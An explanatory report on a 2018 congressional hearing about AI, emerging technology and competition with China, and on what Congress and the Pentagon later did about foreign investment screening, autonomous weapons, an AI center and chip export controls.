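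Carter's most serious warning was that the PLA would have a reason to strike first if it ever felt sure that it could cripple American forces for long enough to gain the upper hand. American ships, aircraft and missiles depend on satellites and data networks, which China was learning to jam, hack or destroy. Such an attack works best as a surprise, because the victim soon repairs the damage and closes the gaps. Carter attributed the slogan "No satellites, no fight" to Chinese military thinkers, though he gave no source for it. By this reasoning, China's technology only has to be good enough to make American systems useless, even if it is not "as good as ours", and comparing research papers or AI models would not show whether it is good enough to do that.

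China had already shown some of the necessary skills. It had destroyed a satellite in a 2007 test, and Cheng told Langevin that lasers now appealed to the Chinese because they could disable a satellite without scattering debris. Some of Carter's evidence was weaker. On electronic warfare, he cited an article headlined "Ship collisions raise specter of Chinese electronic warfare", but by November 2017 the US Navy had blamed that summer's collisions on errors by its own crews.

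Later research supports his reading of Chinese strategy. Probasco and colleagues describe a PLA doctrine called system destruction warfare, which aims to paralyze an enemy by hitting its sensors, communications and command systems. They also found many requests for AI tools to detect American naval forces and counter American satellites.

Still, a first strike would be riskier than Carter suggested. The PLA has weak points in its own networks, according to CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, and it has more to lose from retaliation as it relies more on data and AI. An attack on satellites could also lead to nuclear war. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, published a month after the hearing, listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might draw a nuclear response. These risks should make China more cautious, but two militaries that depend on fragile networks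 may both be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

To make American forces harder to cripple, Carter wanted troops to train in "analog mode", without data links, and every new weapon to keep some basic function without satellites. He also wanted to replace a few expensive satellites with large groups of small, cheap ones, so that losing one would matter less. The war in Ukraine has since given some support to that last idea. On the day Russia invaded in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network. Starlink, which uses thousands of small satellites, then kept Ukrainian units connected despite Russian jamming.

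Austin Scott, the Georgia Republican, liked the satellites but complained that the Pentagon wanted to retire the A-10 attack aircraft and JSTARS, a radar plane that tracks vehicles on the ground, while both were in use in current conflicts. He said their replacements might work in a war that "may or may not exist" in 10 to 20 years. Scott had a local interest, since the JSTARS fleet was based in Georgia, but his objection is fair, because money for a possible war with China does come out of forces that are fighting now. However, a large radar plane is an easy target for an enemy with modern missiles. Carter never had to answer, because Scott moved straight on to another question. The Air Force retired its last JSTARS in 2023.

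Cheng thought that organization could matter as much as equipment. He wrote that Britain and France had more tanks than Germany in 1940, but Germany had organized its tanks better. He thought the PLA Strategic Support Force, which China had created in 2015 to combine space, cyber and electronic warfare, might be a modern equivalent. No other military had done this, and he wrote that it "may well be" a "fundamental, devastating breakthrough". In April 2024, China dissolved the force and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force.

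### Autonomous weapons

Carter urged the Pentagon not to rule out weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. He quoted the Secretary of Defense's 2016 statement that there would "never be true autonomy" in the use of force. Carter thought this sensible for the AI of the time, because people and machines working together did better than machines alone. But he wanted to replace "never" with "not until", meaning that the military should wait until autonomous weapons could outperform such teams, including in making ethically acceptable choices about when to fire.

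The rule is attractive because it depends on how well the weapons work. It does not specify who would judge their performance, or what test could show that a machine's choice to kill was ethically acceptable. It also conflicts with Carter's other argument, that Russia and China were unlikely to show restraint and that their machines could overwhelm American defenses. If China fielded such weapons early, the Pentagon would be under pressure to field its own before they had passed any test.

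Carter also claimed that private individuals could already build simple autonomous killing machines cheaply. His source was *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film by campaigners against such weapons. The film warned about what might be possible but did not demonstrate a working device.

The Pentagon's written policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Its 2012 directive, which Scharre's group drafted, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the human judgment requirement.

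China's intentions are still unclear. The PLA's newspaper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026) questions that promise in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA hopes AI advice will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, which could make its officers less willing to overrule a machine.

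In 2026 the debate in Washington turned to whether a supplier could set its own limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, a position close to Carter's "not until". The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

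The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

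The dispute gives some support to Scharre's argument about fusion, because a Chinese company would find it much harder to set conditions for the PLA and then fight its government in court. But Scharre had mainly blamed slow and awkward purchasing, whereas in this case the Pentagon already had a contract with the company and the two disagreed over what the technology could be used for.

### Other dangers in the technology

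Scharre warned that machine learning has weaknesses, which he compared to the flaws that hackers exploit in ordinary software. He imagined someone tricking an airport's AI luggage scanner to "sneak a bomb through". Researchers had already shown that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image recognition system mislabel a picture. These weaknesses complicate the case for fusion, because a military that adopts commercial AI faster also takes on its flaws faster. The PLA seems aware of the problem, since one of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues found was for software to analyze uncertainty in a learning system.

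When Langevin asked how policy affected investment in autonomous weapons, Scharre said that the Pentagon had separate policies for a few technologies, such as autonomy and directed energy, but no general process for new ones. He thought the largest gap was in human enhancement, where a laboratory that wanted to give soldiers a drug to improve their performance had no decision-making body to ask for permission.

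Langevin also asked how the United States could lead in setting international norms, and mentioned Elon Musk's view that AI is the biggest threat to humanity's existence. None of the witnesses discussed that threat. Cheng came closest to answering the question about norms. He said China wanted only governments to write the rules for the internet, and he recommended giving companies and other groups a say in the rules for AI and genetic engineering. That would suit American companies but would do little about weapons, which governments control. Probasco and colleagues recommend talks with China about military AI, though they doubt that either country would accept binding commitments.

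Gene editing worried Abraham even more than AI did, because any normal molecular biology laboratory could do it. Carter had some hope that scientists would act ethically, because they had trained at institutions that "instill within them a certain set of values". Ten months after the hearing, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who had trained at Rice and Stanford universities, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Although he meant no harm, scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

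## What the witnesses told Congress to do, and what Congress did

The witnesses supported both denying American technology to China and strengthening the United States regardless of what China did. They agreed that Pentagon purchasing worked badly, but they disagreed about technology lists, public money and a new AI center.

### Screening foreign investment

In January 2018 the main tool for denying China access to American technology was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign deals for national security risk. President Ford created it in 1975, and a 1988 law gave the president power to block a deal. CFIUS could review any merger, acquisition or takeover that "could result in foreign control" of an American business, as Clark quoted the law. Companies usually filed voluntarily, but CFIUS could open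 a case itself. It could clear a deal, impose conditions such as a firewall around sensitive work, or refer it to the president.

Speier asked Scharre what level of foreign ownership triggered a review. "Fifty percent, I want to say," he answered, and he suggested lowering it to about 25. But the regulations set no such threshold. They defined control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether through a majority of votes, a dominant minority, board seats or a contract. A foreign investor with 20 percent of the votes and the right to choose the chief executive could already have control, so a 25 percent trigger would have missed some deals that CFIUS could review.

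Carter described the gap more accurately a few minutes later. An investor with too small a stake to control a company may still get access to its technology and thinking, so he wanted CFIUS to cover non-controlling investments. He also wanted it to consider "enabling commodities" such as data. His example was the Chinese payments company Ant Financial, whose deal to buy the American firm MoneyGram had collapsed a week earlier because CFIUS would not approve it.

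Carter opposed the broad limits on Chinese investment that a DIUx report had recommended in 2017. In his written statement, he called them unlikely to work because investors can disguise where their money comes from more easily than officials can trace it, and he thought the limits might push China toward more espionage. He wanted CFIUS to block the few dangerous deals and allow the rest, while the US government pressed China to open its market to the companies that had accepted Chinese money.

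Four hours earlier, another House subcommittee had held a hearing on CFIUS. The House Financial Services Committee's *Evaluating CFIUS* (2018) records testimony from Derek Scissors, an economist who tracks Chinese deals. He said that Chinese investment in the United States had fallen by about half in 2017, to around $25 billion, with almost no successful technology deals. The drop suggests that the problem was already shrinking, but his database leaves out deals under $100 million, so it would miss most of the start-up stakes that worried Cheng and Carter.

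Two Democrats at that hearing, Gwen Moore and Dan Kildee, also said that CFIUS lacked the staff for its existing work, let alone for more. Nobody mentioned this problem in the afternoon.

### Who would have caught "Orange Venture Capital"?

Cheng thought China could avoid CFIUS by working from inside the United States. He imagined a firm called Orange Venture Capital, with an American address and Chinese money. He proposed a new body, perhaps inside the Securities and Exchange Commission, that could make such firms disclose their members and the source of their money, and might also have the power to judge their investments.

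Basing a fund in the United States protected it from CFIUS review less than Cheng suggested. If a foreigner controls the general partner, the manager that runs a fund, every fund it runs counts as foreign, according to Covington's *CFIUS Reform* (2018). Cleary Trade Watch's *Is Your U.S. Sponsored Private Equity Fund a Foreign Person for CFIUS* (2021) warned that a foreign investor with the power to block the general partner's removal may also make a fund foreign, whatever the fund's documents say about control. The main gap in CFIUS's coverage was foreigners who invested as limited partners, supplying money to a fund with an American manager. Hogan Lovells (2018) explained that they had traditionally been outside CFIUS's reach because they usually controlled nothing.

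If a Chinese state company supplies 80 percent of Orange's money and Orange buys a noncontrolling 15 percent stake in an AI start-up, the result depends on who runs Orange. The last row of the table shows the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which Congress passed that summer.

| Rule | American manager, silent Chinese investor | Manager under Chinese control |
|---|---|---|
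| Law in January 2018 | Not caught: Orange is not foreign | Not caught: Orange does not control the start-up |
| Scharre's 25 percent threshold | Not caught | Not caught: the stake is too small |
| Carter's non-controlling stakes | Probably not caught | Caught |
| Cheng's disclosure body | Caught, if Orange reports honestly | Caught, if Orange reports honestly |
| FIRRMA | Not caught while the investor stays silent | Caught if Orange gets a board seat, technical secrets or a say in key decisions |

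Only Cheng's proposal would have caught the silent investor, and Carter's point about disguised money is a serious objection to it. Congress never created the body Cheng proposed. A 2021 law required many companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which would include a Delaware firm like Orange.

FIRRMA followed Carter's approach most closely. It extended review to non-controlling stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data. ArentFox Schiff's *Foreign Minority Investors Beware* noted that the proposed rules did not cover limited partners who had no role in choosing or managing a fund's investments. The final rules took effect in February 2020. A related protection for limited partners on a fund's advisory committee was still in force in July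 2026, according to the eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*. Scharre's 25 percent figure also has a counterpart in the rules, which require an investor to file in advance if it is buying at least 25 percent of such a business and a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of the investor.

### The dispute over technology lists

Larsen recalled that when Congress last revised the CFIUS law, the worry was Middle Eastern companies buying ports. He asked how to write a law that would not need to be revised for each new technology. Scharre suggested requiring the executive branch to keep a regularly updated list of critical technologies. Larsen compared this to export controls, which require a license to send certain goods and know-how abroad.

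Cheng warned that there "is every incentive to add yet another technology to the list" and none to remove one. An official may be blamed later for leaving out something dangerous, but not for a start-up that never found an investor. Carter objected that the civilian uses of AI and quantum technology were so extensive that any list broad enough to protect security "risks crippling our future economic potential". Clark added that many observers believed similar Cold War controls had harmed American security by sending buyers to less restrictive European sellers.

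Carter's other argument, which is harder to answer, was that AI gets its military value from combining many technologies that look harmless on their own. A list would miss such combinations, but so would reviewing deals one at a time, the approach Carter preferred.

Congress still chose to use lists of technologies. *Trump Signs National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (Thomas, 2018) reported that the law required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and control their export. The law also required the Pentagon to keep its own list of critical programs, technologies and research areas. The export provision partly replaced an earlier plan for CFIUS to review joint ventures abroad, which American companies had opposed. Scharre and Carter had both wanted CFIUS to cover joint ventures.

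At first, neither Cheng's fear nor Carter's came true. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 broad categories, including AI and quantum computing, but it was slow to impose controls, and the ones it imposed were narrow. One of the first, in January 2020, covered a type of software for analyzing satellite images.

### Research, people and purchasing

Carter wanted the government to pay for basic research that might take 20 or 30 years to produce results, because companies rarely would. He said he would put "a lot of money" into quantum computing. Scharre agreed about quantum technology but doubted that AI needed more public money when Google and Facebook were spending so much on it. Cheng preferred lighter regulation and prizes like the XPRIZE, which had drawn private companies into spaceflight. Carter thought regulation could help, because companies would invest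 more in self-driving cars once they knew who was liable for a crash.

Scharre considered talent more important than investment screening because "dollars are fungible; people are ultimately the most valuable asset". He told O'Rourke that it was too early to measure the harm from the Trump administration's immigration policies, but that uncertainty alone could send researchers elsewhere. Carter wanted Chinese students to come to the United States and stay, and called efforts to keep them out "misguided". He also questioned the usual call for more science graduates, since the country was short of AI and materials specialists but had a surplus in chemistry and biotechnology. Cheng did not discuss immigration.

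**Purchasing.** Scharre said that the Pentagon's buying process suited an aircraft carrier, which is expensive and lasts 50 years, but not software. Companies complained to him about red tape, delays, low profits and government claims on their intellectual property. Cheng said that the Pentagon was a small customer for Google or Microsoft but still expected them to be grateful for its business, as if it were the 1950s. Scott said that if the Pentagon came to depend on a private firm, a Chinese buyer might acquire the firm and its technology, so buying more from start-ups could increase the need for screening.

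Cheng had disagreed with the other two witnesses about the vacant White House science post. Scharre said that only the White House could coordinate research spending across agencies and connect it to immigration policy. The Senate confirmed the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier to the post in January 2019.

### An AI center for the Pentagon

Khanna asked whether the Pentagon should create an AI center. Scharre and Carter said yes. Carter noted that the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers that included technology executives, had already "recommended exactly this". When Khanna asked whether the center should be separate from the Pentagon, like the Los Alamos laboratory, Scharre said no. He argued that companies were already inventing the technology, so the center's job would be to bring it into the military.

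Cheng expected a center to be "yet another bureaucracy" working under the same bad purchasing rules. He also doubted that the armed services would use what it produced, since they were still resisting drones, a much more mature technology. "You can lead the horse to AI," he said. He admitted that these doubts did not rule out a center, but they do make counting its projects a poor way to judge it.

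### From the hearing to the 2019 defense act

On 28 January Stefanik cited the hearing in her article for The Washington Times and promised to turn what her subcommittee had learned into action "in the coming weeks". On 20 March she introduced H.R. 5356 (Congressional Record, 2018). The bill, the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2018), proposed an independent commission of 11 members, with up to $10 million, to study American competitiveness in AI, research funding, recruitment, foreign investment, ethics and the risk that military AI could escalate a conflict.

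Congress nearly left the commission out of the NDAA. The subcommittee's early May draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense Authorization Bill*, replaced it with a review inside the Pentagon, although the draft copied several questions from the commission bill. The draft also proposed an AI oversight council under the new under secretary for research. Senators introduced a separate bill for the commission on 9 May, and the final law included the commission.

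President Trump signed the NDAA on 13 August at Fort Drum, in Stefanik's district. Three parts matter most here:

- **Section 1051** created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.
- **Section 238** ordered a plan for moving AI into military use and, as Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018) explained, gave the Secretary of Defense a year to name a senior official to coordinate the work.
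- **FIRRMA** widened CFIUS's powers. It also allowed CFIUS to charge filing fees, which helped with the shortage of resources that Moore and Kildee had described.

The Pentagon had already created its AI center, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). In June Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to set it up. By December it had nearly 30 staff and two early projects, one to predict when equipment would need maintenance and one to help with disaster relief.

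Congress did less of what the witnesses wanted on talent. Thomas lists no immigration measure among the law's research provisions, and the final text dropped a House proposal for a plan to meet the Pentagon's need for scientists and engineers. The law instead ordered an effort to protect university research from foreign exploitation, including exploitation through programs that recruit scientists. Congress did more for quantum research, creating a coordinated Pentagon research program where the subcommittee's draft had asked only for a briefing.

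### How much did the hearing cause?

The best evidence that the hearing mattered comes from Stefanik. At a subcommittee hearing on 11 December 2018, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), she said that members had studied rivals' investments in AI. These included China's "whole-of-society approach", a phrase she had credited to Cheng in January. She said the committee had acted "in response". But she was describing a year of work that also included an industry roundtable in June, and as chairwoman she had an obvious interest in presenting new laws as the result of her subcommittee's work.

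The claim that the hearing shaped legislation is weakest for FIRRMA, which would almost certainly have passed without the testimony. Senator John Cornyn and Representative Robert Pittenger had introduced the bill in November 2017 after a yearlong study, and Carter's written statement endorsed "the proposed legislation", including its coverage of non-controlling stakes. The Financial Services Committee handled the bill in the House. On the morning of the hearing, before the witnesses testified, that committee's subcommittee chairman, Andy Barr, was already aiming to get a law to the president before the August recess.

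The evidence that the hearing led to the JAIC is also weak. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed an AI center before Khanna asked about one, and the Pentagon created it without waiting for Congress. Deasy said only that its formation "dovetailed" with section 238.

The hearing probably had more influence on the commission and section 238. Within three weeks of the hearing, Stefanik had promised action, and within ten she had introduced her bill. The bill covered several subjects that the witnesses had stressed, but none of them had suggested a commission. The subcommittee also ignored some of the witnesses' advice. Scharre had urged Congress to build on the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons, but the subcommittee's May draft ordered a plan to close it or transfer its work. The final law added the option of keeping it. The hearing seems to have given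 Stefanik arguments and momentum for an AI bill, but the bill's design seems to have come from elsewhere.

The commission, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. Schmidt had also led the Defense Innovation Board, and Scharre had told O'Rourke that immigration was Schmidt's top concern. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In August 2025 it had that office report to the research under secretary, which is closer to the arrangement Stefanik had wanted in 2018.

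### The missing subject: chips

The United States now tries to slow Chinese AI mainly by restricting advanced computer chips, an idea that nobody raised at the hearing. Carter came closest when he called high-end chips a "critical enabler" of AI, according to the House Armed Services Committee's record. He also asked which resources the United States should have and other countries should not, but he gave data as his example.

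In 2015 the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, one of the two Chinese supercomputers that Cheng praised. A year later China unveiled the other, TaihuLight, which used only Chinese processors. China had been developing those processors before the ban, but the case still suggested that restrictions could give China more reason to make its own chips.

The commission addressed chipmaking, which the witnesses had missed. It recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China and working with allies to restrict sales of the machines needed to make chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

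Part of Carter's objection to lists doesn't apply to chips, because a rule can define them by measurable performance and only a few companies make the best ones. But companies can design chips to stay under a limit. The 2022 rule covered powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered China a version that exchanged data at 400, and a year later the department dropped the speed test and wrote a broader rule. The change is much closer to Cheng's prediction that lists grow.

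The Commerce Department has also loosened some export controls. In January 2026 it began to consider sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Sellers must meet conditions that include independent testing in the United States and a cap on the number shipped. The department kept the presumption of refusal for faster chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation.
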